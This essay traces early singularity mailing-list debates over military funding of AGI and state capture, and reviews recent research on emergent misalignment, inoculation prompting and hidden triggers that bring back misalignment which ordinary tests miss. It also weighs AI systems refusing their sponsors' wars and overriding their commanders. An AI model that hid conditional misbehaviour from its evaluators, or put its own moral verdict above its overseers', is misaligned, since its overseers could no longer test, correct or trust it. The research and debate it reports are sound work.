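# Military funding and state control of advanced AI: the early singularity writers' worries and the rules that followed

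## The early writers, the AI they expected and who paid for research

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans make further change too fast to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and by the end of that decade people who took it seriously were discussing it on mailing lists. Between about 2000 and 2005, some of them argued over whether armed forces should fund work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and whether a government would take over any project that succeeded. Others replied that a commercial sponsor would bring the same dangers. Armed forces now buy general-purpose AI models from private companies, and governments have written rules for that trade, so the old arguments can be compared with current practice.

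A small group made these arguments in emails, often written quickly. Its members disagreed on basic points and never settled on a doctrine.

### The lists and the people on them

The oldest of the lists was Extropians, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), a self-taught AI theorist then aged 19, described its favourite subjects as spectacular machines, futuristic science and "anarchocapitalistic ethics", the view that markets and private agreements could replace the state. Suspicion of governments was therefore present on the list before anyone asked who should fund an AI. Yudkowsky also complained that nobody on Extropians had the resources to do anything, and he announced a new list, with each subscription subject to approval, for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. He remarked that his circle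 had plenty of brains relative to its money and that he would relax the entry standards for millionaires.

The SL4 list, short for "shock level four", followed in February 2000. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, traces the name to Yudkowsky's idea that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. SL4 was for the most shocking material, and its main topic was AGI. The list was moderated, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced subjects over the basics.

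On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Donations funded its work. In the winter of 2005–2006, the investor Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in gifts.

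Four other people matter to the argument. Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind, a company trying to build AI commercially, and later became SIAI's director of research. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate AI and quarrelled with SIAI about it. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher on artificial neural networks, predicted a war between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people who wanted to stop them. Stephen Reed managed projects funded by the US military at Cycorp, an AI company in Austin, Texas, and was the only person in this group who could describe defence funding from first-hand experience.

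### Seed AI and the single leading project

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. The first version might not be very intelligent, but each improvement makes it a better programmer, which lets it write a still better version of itself.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described two speeds at which an AI might improve itself. In a slow takeoff, the system needs months or years to pass human ability. It works inside the existing economy and balance of power, and people can always shut down an early version. In a hard takeoff, it reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours and soon commands nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. No human institution can bargain with it after that. Yudkowsky recommended designing for a hard takeoff as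 a safety margin, but he also thought it the likeliest outcome. In a hard takeoff, the first self-improving AI to pass human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power" over the world.

The worry about ownership depends on this expectation. Competitors, courts and voters have some time to deal with a bad owner if the leading project is a few months ahead of several rivals. But if it is a few weeks from being unstoppable, whoever controls it at that moment may decide the outcome for everybody.

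Yudkowsky's answer was Friendly AI, an AI built to have and keep goals that are good for people. He called an AI friendly if it acts in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them, and he applied the term to any system advanced enough to make real-world plans. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the machine being stupid or believing something false, since a self-improving system would outgrow them. He did not trust a list of prohibitions either. He divided the work into three problems: getting particular decisions right, building a system that can learn what right decisions are, and building one that wants to learn. He thought the last was unique to Friendly AI, because a machine that wants to be corrected can recover from its programmers' mistakes.

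On this view, it should not matter who owns a finished Friendly AI, because the AI would work out for itself how to use its power. Yudkowsky was explicit that its programmers would not get to choose. The difficulty is finishing it, because an immature system depends on the people who train it, and those people depend on whoever pays them.

The case for a single runaway project rested on an argument about feedback, not on a working system, and not all list members accepted it. In *SIAI critique*, a web page about his quarrel with the institute, Hibbard reports Goertzel's suggestion that much of the dispute was about how quickly the singularity would develop. That seems right, since people who expect a hard takeoff will ask what is inside the machine when it starts, rather than about the laws and elections that naturally concern people who expect years of gradual change.

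Yudkowsky also expected that as computing got cheaper, building an AI would take less skill and more and more groups would be able to do it. In one scenario, computing power is so abundant that crude methods work and a project can move faster by skipping Friendliness. He guessed that humanity might then survive if there were ten leading projects but not if there were a hundred. He thought that if societies outlawed AI research, the leader at any given time would more likely be a fringe group or a rogue state.

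"Capture" means a state gaining control of an AI project through funding, contract terms, legal compulsion or seizure, which the list writers feared. Of these, AI researchers of the time knew only funding well.

### What the military was paying for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supports research with possible military use, had been a leading funder of American AI for decades. From 1983 to 1993 it ran a programme called Strategic Computing, which cost about $1 billion on top of its ordinary research spending. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of the programme, describes how the agency used fear of a Japanese project, the Fifth Generation, to win the extra money from Congress. Individual programme managers then awarded grants largely on their own judgement.

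DARPA's stated goal was machine intelligence, but it tied each line of AI research to a military application. Computer vision was mainly for a self-driving land vehicle. Natural-language research was mainly for a battle-management system, and speech recognition was for both that system and an electronic assistant for pilots. All three applications needed expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. Existing expert systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules running at 12,000 a second.

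The computers got faster, but the expert systems did not scale, and Roland and Shiman concluded that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. It did produce useful technology, including parallel computing and DART, a logistics planner that the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Roland and Shiman, DART alone saved the Department of Defense more than the whole programme had cost. DARPA's director at the time said DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months. He was not a neutral judge, and as the reviewer points out, his claim could equally show how little anyone had invested in AI.

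In 1988 DARPA also proposed an eight-year, $390 million programme on neural networks, the ancestors of today's AI models. *Military Funding*, a short essay hosted by Swarthmore College, notes that all seven defence applications on the agency's list were sonar, radar or infrared sensor systems. The agency hoped to have a system as intelligent as a bee within five years, and its deputy director said that bees compare well with smart weapons. The essay also discusses whether researchers may take such money, a question later debated on SL4, and leaves the decision to each researcher's conscience.

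These sums are what DARPA spent or wanted to spend, not its share of the field's funding. The US Department of Commerce put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994, so one year of commercial sales came close to what Strategic Computing had spent in ten years. Private money was already available to people who could sell something, but researchers who wanted to pursue general intelligence, with no product in sight, had fewer sources of funding.

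Roland and Shiman concluded more broadly that an agency of DARPA's size can speed up a technology that is ready to be developed but cannot force a breakthrough before then. If so, a military sponsor has much more influence over what researchers work on than over when a breakthrough arrives. On the record of the 1980s, it looks doubtful that a general could buy the first AGI, but the worry remains that defence needs would shape whatever researchers did build.

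### Cycorp's contracts

Cycorp is one example of this dependence. Its product, Cyc, was a huge hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, written in a formal language so that a program could reason with it. Douglas Lenat had begun the work at a research consortium in Austin, and Cycorp became an independent company in 1995.

When Reed joined SL4, another member asked what Cycorp meant by saying it was working to create "a real AI". Reed (2002), in *Re: JOIN Stephen Reed*, replied on 20 May with an inventory in which DARPA appears three times:

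- Rapid Knowledge Formation (RKF) paid for tools that let people add knowledge to Cyc more easily.
- The DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML) extended Cyc's understanding of structured sources of knowledge.
- Under Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD), Cycorp supplied the common vocabulary that its partners' text-reading software needed to find relationships among people and things in counter-terrorism work.

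Cycorp's first commercial product, Cyc-Secure, looked for ways an adversary could break into a computer network. Reed said it was in use at "a strategic military facility".

Most of this work was unglamorous. Reed's plan for the next year of DAML, *Cycorp Intent of Work* (2002), put most of the effort into automatically matching DAML's terms to Cyc's. Cycorp's final report on RKF describes a knowledge-entry system called KRAKEN, which went through three annual evaluations. Although funding came and went, some of the same firms kept receiving it. Teknowledge, one of the subcontractors, had also worked on Strategic Computing, and in 1987 DARPA had been about to cancel a Teknowledge contract for expert systems.

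By Reed's own description, Cyc was not close to being a seed AI. It held more than 100,000 terms and over a million facts, but averaged ten statements per term, which he conceded was far too few. It had no goal-directed behaviour, started no tasks on its own and could not modify its own code. He nevertheless sketched a way for it to become a seed AI, which was to give Cyc the vocabulary to describe its own behaviour, let its knowledge base govern that behaviour, and elaborate from there. So at least one company with DARPA contracts had an employee who saw its work as a step towards the kind of AI that worried people on SL4.

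Reed also promised that these future steps would appear in OpenCyc, the free public edition, for anyone on the list to examine and extend. At this early stage, military sponsorship had not meant secrecy. It is unclear whether the promise would have been kept if the system had worked.

### Wales and Rogers on machines in war

Members of both lists followed military technology closely. In *RE: The military in 2025*, posted to Extropians, Pruitt (2000) pointed to autonomous weapons already in development. SL4's most direct exchange on the subject came on 6 March 2001, between James Rogers and Jimmy Wales, who had co-founded Wikipedia two months earlier.

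Rogers had said that machines able to match soldiers would cost vastly more than the soldiers. Wales thought this missed the point of thinking about the singularity. He argued that such machines would become cheap if computing costs kept falling for another 20 or 30 years. He asked list members to imagine a thousand or a million times as much computing power per dollar, and gave the example of a machine gun that a soldier would aim and fire as usual, but that would time each shot to hit enemies and miss friends.

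Rogers (2001) replied less than two hours later, in *Re: Military applications of SI*, that weapons run up against physical limits long before computational ones. The most advanced targeting systems then in testing used old, slow processors because those were fast enough. Designers were limited instead by the strength, hardness, weight and heat resistance of materials, since a computer could already send commands faster than any mechanism could carry them out. He added that technology as advanced as Wales imagined would change so much else that current ideas of warfare would be obsolete anyway.

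He then raised several objections to the gun. Soldiers often have good reason to shoot at things other than people. Humans cannot always tell friend from enemy even at arm's length, because an enemy may wear their uniform, or hide his rifle and pass for a civilian. The gun would have to decide and swing its barrel within a few hundredths of a second, through muzzle blast and recoil. Also, no single soldier carries a .50 calibre machine gun. He concluded that machines would continue to evaluate sensor data, control fire and give advice, and that "Humans will still pull the trigger."

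Rogers clearly knew more about weapons, but his two objections are hard to reconcile. Recoil is a materials problem, while recognising a disguised enemy takes perception and judgement, which Wales expected to become easily available. By saying that no machine could do it, Rogers conceded that intelligence was, after all, one of the limits on weapons. He was closer to right about the near future. The New York Times' *Machines Are Filling In for Troops*, an article shared on SL4 in April 2002, quoted officials who wanted robots for guard duty and other dull or dangerous jobs, while military planners still regarded soldiers, pilots and sailors as essential in the short run.

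Both men were talking about better weapons. A seed AI raises a different problem, because its sponsor would be funding a mind that later makes its own decisions. One question is how a military sponsor would affect the AI. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Military Friendly AI*, was less worried that combat would corrupt it than that commanders who wanted a docile tool would cripple its moral development. The other question is whether a government that saw an AGI coming would leave it in the hands of the people building it.

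## The argument that a military sponsor would stunt an AI's moral development

On 27 June 2002, about five weeks after Reed listed Cycorp's DARPA projects for SL4, Yudkowsky wrote to the list about whether a military project could safely build a Friendly AI. He would have liked to answer that it was too dangerous to consider, but he could find nothing in his own theory to support that. He spent much of the post conceding the point to Reed, then explained what did worry him.

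### What Yudkowsky conceded to Reed

In Yudkowsky's restatement, Reed argues that conscientious people serve in armies, follow orders and program weapons without ruining their characters. A young Friendly AI, which still relies on its programmers for moral guidance, could therefore do the same work without moral harm. Yudkowsky accepted this for an AI that advises a commander in battle and for one that controls a weapon directly.

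He thought that killing for what seem like good reasons might corrupt a human, but he saw no way for it to affect a Friendly AI. He rejected the idea that one might "get a taste for attacking humans". He thought it mattered that the researcher was honest with the AI, even if the researcher was wrong. If an immature AI fought in an unjust war because its programmers sincerely believed in the war, it should say "Oops" when it grew up, and get over it.

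Yudkowsky then considered a harder case, in which a researcher tells the AI that a war is unjust but that the AI should fight in it anyway, because the funding will let it grow into something that saves more lives than it took. The researcher also tells it not to second-guess his ethics because it is still too young. Yudkowsky wrote that only a very alien mind could go along with this without moral aftereffects, and that an AI is such a mind.

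This case fits badly with the rest of the post. The researcher is honest about the war, so by Yudkowsky's rule the AI isn't harmed. But the researcher also orders it not to examine his ethics, and Yudkowsky later treats that kind of order as the main danger. Yudkowsky could reply that the harm starts only when the AI becomes able to object. The researcher would then have to notice when that happens, even though his funding depends on his not noticing.

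Yudkowsky was defending the AI in this story rather than the researcher. He allowed that the researcher might suffer a moral breakdown, or that nobody who tried this juggling act could be trusted to build the AI, and he said that he did not intend to develop military AI himself. He claimed only that combat itself does not permanently damage the AI. In his view, permanent damage requires someone to tell the AI things they do not believe, or to corrupt the feedback it uses to correct its mistakes.

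### Commanders who want a tool

Yudkowsky introduced the real danger with an advertising example that he admitted was contrived. In it, SIAI's main AI produces smaller AIs that cannot improve themselves, and SIAI sells them to companies for targeting advertisements. A customer then complains that its AI refuses to target cigarette ads. He wrote that SIAI would refund the money and hold an enormous celebration, because the AI would have found a flaw in its programmers' moral reasoning. He thought this unlikely to happen so early, unless an AI could detect signs of rationalisation in people's typing or voices.

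He expected a military project to react differently to an AI that refused to fight in certain wars. The project's staff would first override the AI, wasting a major opportunity to encourage its moral judgement. They would probably also give it rationalisations for the war and for continuing to act as a tool, which could cripple its development. If the AI saw through the rationalisations and still refused, the researchers might alter it directly to make it obey. He wrote that this would "definitely break Friendliness development".

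The harm he had in mind was therefore much larger than one badly fought war. His whole approach relied on an AI that wants to be corrected and can recover from its programmers' errors. If a sponsor treats each moral objection as a fault and removes it, the system becomes less able to find other errors, including ones unrelated to war. A seed AI damaged in this way would then go on to become superintelligent.

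His other example concerns two copies of a Friendly AI serving on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky strongly suspected that at least one would stop fighting once they could communicate, whereas a rifle works equally well for either side. He cited the economist Robin Hanson on why certain rational agents cannot agree to disagree. Robert Aumann proved the underlying theorem in 1976. It states that if two rational reasoners start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of some fact are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Copies of one AI would share their priors and values, so after an honest exchange they should agree about which side, if either, was in the right.

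The example depends on two assumptions that the theorem does not provide. Each clone has to trust the other's messages, even though the other's owner has a strong reason to fake them. The clones' values also can't include loyalty to their own side. Two AIs whose goal was to help whichever army deployed them could agree about every fact and still keep fighting. Such an AI would be very capable, but it would still be a tool in Yudkowsky's terms.

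He thought that Friendly AI was compatible with building a "soldier of conscience", who would die rather than fight for the wrong side, but incompatible with building weapons. He therefore judged military funding by asking whether a DARPA grant would specify such a soldier and whether anyone could explain the idea to a general. As an outsider, he did not claim to know, but if someone familiar with the military said no, he would take that as a strong reason not to develop a seed AI with funds intended for a weapons system. He added that commercial sponsors could do the same damage. Reed, who had managed a DARPA project at Cycorp, was the obvious person on the list to ask.

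The test counts against funding for weapons, but it doesn't apply to much of what DARPA paid Cycorp for, because nobody expected vocabulary and knowledge-entry software to refuse anything.

### Whether an AI grows up

The argument assumes that an AI's moral judgement improves as it matures, much as a child's does. In 2002 such an AI existed only as a design. Reed said that Cyc did not yet have reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties) or a robust understanding of ordinary language, so nobody could have corrupted it with bad feedback or used specious arguments to persuade it to go to war.

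Language models are a better test, because they learn from examples and feedback, and because training in one area can change how they behave in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. In these, an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for, and did not warn them about it. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

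None of these experiments, or the later ones that built on them, studied military training, and the researchers did not make the comparison with Yudkowsky's post themselves. The comparison rests on a resemblance, since in each case a developer trains a system to do something that looks harmful in one narrow area and the question is whether the harm stays there.

Other groups have since repeated the main result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a replication on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the insecure-code training raised misalignment on all six benchmarks. The increase was 23.1 percentage points for deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 13.4 on the study's own alignment questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in two OpenAI models and two Qwen models, the full set compared,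 based on 30 sampled answers to each of eight open-ended questions.

However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment in another model, Qwen3-32B, after training on insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions. They could predict some of this variation from a model's internal activity before the narrow training, so the outcome depends partly on what the model was like beforehand.

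*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models with stronger initial alignment deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60 across open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. This may be partly because they had further to fall, but a good start clearly did not protect them. That does not help Reed's side, whose case would be stronger if well-behaved models resisted the damage.

These results support part of Yudkowsky's picture, since bad training in one area can damage a system's conduct in others. There is much less support for his claim that a mature AI would say "Oops", because the models did not repair themselves and researchers had to do it. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them again on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. With the full 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the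 researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the earlier code training, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

That is close to a complete repair, but the people who retrained the model knew it was damaged and wanted to fix it. A sponsor who mistook the damage for loyalty would have no reason to pay for the second round of training.

### Whether an honest explanation protects it

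One of Betley and colleagues' control experiments comes closest to Yudkowsky's claim about honesty. They kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on secure programming. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers hypothesised that this was because the assistant now had an innocent reason to write insecure code.

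This result partly fits Yudkowsky's prediction, since the same act did no general damage once somebody had explained it. But Yudkowsky thought the AI was protected by the researcher believing what he tells it, and here the researchers had invented the class. A plausible story was enough. The models had only text to go on, so the result does not show that a more perceptive AI would be fooled, but it does suggest that a sponsor who lies convincingly could get the same protection as one who tells the truth.

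Later experiments separated the explanation even further from honesty. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a short instruction to each training example asking for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without the instruction. They began with harmless traits, training GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model afterwards replied in English, often still in capitals.

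Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Training changes a model more when an example differs from what the model predicted. If the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

They then used the method against emergent misalignment from three sets of training data. One contained insecure code, and another reward hacking, in which an assistant games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The third contained only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

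That instruction describes the assistant as evil, which helps because it accounts for the bad behaviour in advance, though it doesn't justify it. A more accurate description of the model, as often making a subtle error in its code but otherwise helpful and honest, also worked. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the errors had no such effect. So the content of the explanation matters a great deal, but it does not have to give a good reason for the behaviour.

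The examples of unpopular tastes matter for Reed's position because they produced misalignment even though there is nothing wrong with, say, liking recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in them. If so, developers cannot assume that a model will draw the same moral from its training as they would. A defender of military work could argue that insecure code is a poor comparison, because secretly sabotaging a user is wrong, whereas lawful military service in a just war is not, so a model would have no bad intentions to infer from openly requested military work. The defender may be right about the ethics, but a model might still infer bad intentions from that work.

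Explanations of this kind have already been used outside small experiments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that inoculation prompts substantially reduced emergent misalignment in the reinforcement learning the company uses to train its products. In coding tasks, such a prompt might state that reward hacking is allowed.

Dubiński and colleagues then showed that the protection can be partly an illusion. They tested models trained with an explanation and models whose harmful examples were diluted with ordinary ones. They asked both kinds of models the standard questions and versions that contained a reminder of the training.

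| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, the rest harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest ordinary conversation | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, the rest ordinary conversation | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
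| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row returns to the classroom experiment. When the researchers put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, the misalignment that the explanation had seemed to prevent came back. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with or without the classroom wording, so the wording alone did not cause it. The effect also varied between models, and GPT-4o trained on the same examples gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

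Some of the triggers were hard to foresee. After training with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the researchers told it that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, they trained models on biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler's, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The models almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did when given the original one. Some also did when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

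The researchers found that the problem shrinks when a model learns from its own answers, as it does in much reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction to do so. When the model had written the false answers itself, it later gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time under the same instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect but did not remove it.

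If military training worked in the same way, a developer could explain to a model that its targeting work was lawful, test it in ordinary conversation and find nothing wrong. Any harmful behaviour would appear mainly in response to prompts that looked like military work, which are the prompts the model would receive in service. This is speculation from experiments on code, recipes and trivia, but it suggests that honest framing is a weaker safeguard than Yudkowsky believed, and that anyone who relies on it should test the system in the setting where it will be used.

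### Whether a sponsor would punish refusal

Yudkowsky only suspected that a military project would override an AI that refused, and no system of the time could be used to test this. DARPA's requests from the same year give some indirect evidence. Brachman directed the agency's Information Processing Technology Office. His speech to DARPA's 2002 conference, *Systems That Know What They're Doing*, called for computers that reason, learn and respond intelligently to things they have never encountered. That November, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Good Morning, Dave* (2002), DARPA was accepting proposals for a "cognitive system" that would also be aware of its own behaviour and explain itself.

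Within five months of the post, DARPA wanted something that sounded more like a mind than a tool. A system that could explain itself would have helped Yudkowsky's researchers tell a moral objection from a malfunction. But DARPA's list is about competence, such as learning, adapting to surprises, predicting and planning, and does not include the ability to dispute the system's purpose. The inventor Ray Kurzweil commented that if you want autonomous weapons, it helps if they are intelligent, but that doesn't give a military sponsor a reason to want them to have a conscience.

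Later writers were more definite. A blog post, World of Weird Things' *so much for the three laws of robotics…* (2009), argued that software needs a specific task to attract money, and that friendliness was not the main concern of the defence agencies that paid for much AI research. This is plausible, but the post reasoned from incentives and gave no example of an agency punishing a refusal. Grant documents would be a better place to look for the clause that Yudkowsky wanted. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) studied the Department of Defense's grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those addressed to AI researchers. It describes the funding as "enlistment", which does not suggest much room for an AI that declines to take part.

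However, DARPA's programme managers did not all think alike, and given the discretion they had enjoyed under Strategic Computing, one of them might have tolerated an AI that objected. In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots* (2009), Goertzel described speaking to an audience of whom perhaps half were in uniform. He remained generally opposed to war, but he thought that military force might be a good thing to the extent that it helped to bring about a positive singularity. His talk shows that a singularity researcher could raise such subjects with officers, but not that any officer would have paid for a weapon that might refuse to fire.

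Yudkowsky's premise can hold even when commanders mean well. A refusal on moral grounds may look exactly like a software fault, a misread sensor or enemy tampering, and a commander whose troops are under fire will want the system working again before anyone studies why it refused. The advertising example obscures this difficulty because SIAI stood to lose only a refund, which made it easy to celebrate the refusal.

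The post contains the beginnings of a compromise. Yudkowsky imagined that the seed AI would not go to war, but would provide separate AIs to control weapons. A contract could require these weapon-controlling AIs to obey the sponsor and still forbid the sponsor to interfere with the seed AI's development. This would address much of his concern until the seed AI objected to providing more AIs for weapons.

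### The case for an obedient machine

To many people, a weapon that decides for itself which wars are just sounds more dangerous than one that follows orders. Hughes had made a related point in *AI soldiers*, on the Extropians list in the late 1990s. He called a heavily armed autonomous soldier a risky way to try out AI theory. If it was already hard to program a machine not to harm humans, he wrote, then telling it to kill everyone except friends seemed "fraught with peril". He could accept a missile-defence system fixed in one place, but he wanted robot soldiers kept immobile unless their makers were really sure the robots could tell friend from enemy.

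Hughes worried about mistakes in identifying people. Judging a war is harder because it depends on contested facts, predictions and values that decent people disagree about. A machine could be confident and wrong about all of these. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that starts a bad war, but they cannot vote out the people who trained a model. If the AI makes the final decision, those people effectively have a veto over national policy.

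Those people will also have their own views. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (Weissmueller, 2026), prompted partly by Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms, argues that developers who want powerful AI to respect liberty should train it now to be more libertarian. A socialist or a nationalist could make the same proposal with different values. Yudkowsky believed that a properly built Friendly AI would outgrow its programmers' opinions, but a government has no way to check this before giving the AI weapons.

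Reed's analogy with soldiers supports obedience more than refusal. Modern armies generally expect soldiers to disobey plainly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but they do not let each soldier choose which wars to fight. An AI built on this model would refuse to commit a massacre but let the civilian government decide whether to go to war. Yudkowsky's soldier of conscience goes further and will not fight for the wrong side at all.

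However, obedience to lawful command is a safeguard only while the command is lawful. A ruler attempting a coup needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Machines that did this work and obeyed whoever held the codes would remove that obstacle. An AI that disobeys unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful, which is in dispute during a coup. So even an obedient AI needs some moral and political judgement, and a sponsor who removed every sign of independence would also remove that judgement.

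Using many copies of one AI makes both dangers worse. An army can carry on when one soldier refuses an order, and other soldiers may stop one who commits a crime. Copies of a single AI would tend to make the same decision at the same moment, so a mistaken refusal could disarm a country, and there could be nobody to object if the copies obeyed an order they should have refused.

Much also depends on what the AI does after it refuses. Yudkowsky's soldier of conscience declines to fight and accepts the consequences, without turning his gun on his officers or sabotaging their plans. An AI that refused in this way, gave its reasons and let people carry out the task themselves would leave the final decision with them. This is easiest if the machine only advises and humans still pull the trigger, as Rogers expected in 2001. It is much harder with Hughes's missile defence, where the people below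 may have only minutes and refusing to fire also decides who dies.

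## The argument that governments would race for advanced AI or seize it

The early writers had three fears about governments, which they often did not distinguish. Rival states might neglect safety in a race to build an AGI, a state might seize the leading private project, and whoever controlled the AI might be able to rule without the cooperation of voters, courts or the army. Any of these could happen without the others. Two countries can race while their AI companies stay in private hands, a government with no foreign rival might still take over a laboratory, and the head of a company could in principle turn an AI against the government.

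### Early statements of the race

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that competition would make the singularity impossible to prevent. Work toward it would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought competition would also undermine safety. Any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman mind would make it less able than an unrestrained one, so people would tend to build the more dangerous version.

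Vinge mentioned the fear about democracy only in passing. He repeated a remark by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Vinge treated this as one way humanity might die out, and did not discuss how a government would treat citizens it kept but no longer depended on.

Military competition came up on the Extropians list on 25 September 2000. J. R. Molloy had said that the public did not need to pay for AI projects because the US military was already spending millions on them. Franklin Wayne Poley (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that this "could be a nightmare". He asked what would happen if AI was only a decade and some billions of dollars away, money that armed forces could find, and the machines then worked on military science 24 hours a day.

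Samantha Atkins answered within two hours that AI was at least two decades away, because computers as complex as a brain would need a new kind of hardware and the software would not "magically come together". But she added that her AI forecast might need to come down, since she had seen the average forecast for basic nanotechnology drop from more than 20 years to about 12 between March and September. She disputed Poley's dates but not his reasoning, and neither of them discussed whether a race would make the machines less safe.

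De Garis predicted a different kind of war, one over godlike machines in which the two sides could live in the same country. A government on either side would have a reason to seize laboratories, whether to use them or to close them.

### Who slows down first

In June 2002 Yudkowsky cited the prospect of military AI as a reason not to slow research. He was replying to Eugen Leitl, an Extropians member who did not trust any human to build a seed AI. Leitl said that if one was about to take off, people should do an emergency shutdown, using explosives if necessary, and call the "Turing police" to track down its makers.

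Yudkowsky answered that efforts to slow AI would hold back nonprofits and universities before companies, companies before armed forces, and liberal democracies before rogue states. A slowdown would therefore let a worse actor finish first. He preferred to put the effort into building the AI correctly.

Yudkowsky did not explain why restraint would work in that order, but some reasons are obvious. Universities publish their work and depend on public goodwill, companies have money and lawyers, and armed forces can classify what they do. The order also depends on the type of restriction, since a limit on computing power would first affect whoever used the most. Yudkowsky did not consider this, because he expected someone could build an AI with computing power "just lying around in the basement". His argument also happened to favour his own institute, a nonprofit.

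Leitl believed that people could considerably influence when a takeoff began and how fast its early stages went. When Yudkowsky pressed him for a concrete plan, he admitted he had no specific scenario. That was a fair point against Leitl, but the lack of a plan in one email exchange is weak evidence that no plan could work. Yudkowsky later moved closer to Leitl's position. In *Time* magazine in 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If states could enforce it, such a halt would avoid the problem he had described in 2002.

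### An AI that nobody would need to fight over

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a Friendly AI a goal that might remove the motive for seizing it. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider both his request and his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

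The AI would do the same for humanity. In Yudkowsky's summary, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would predict how people's wishes would develop under those conditions and act where those wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and settled a preference was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If it could not find enough agreement, it was supposed to stop safely and visibly.

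One of his stated aims was to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over the AI's starting design. If the finished AI serves everyone's considered wishes, its owner benefits no more than anyone else, and a government gains nothing by seizing it.

Yudkowsky tested this on the least sympathetic builders he could think of, a team of brilliant al-Qaeda programmers who were afraid of making a mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They need advice that would lead even a badly mistaken person out of his errors, and that they could accept from him in return. He thought they would tell the American to rely on what he would want if he were wiser, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims.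 They should then follow the same advice themselves.

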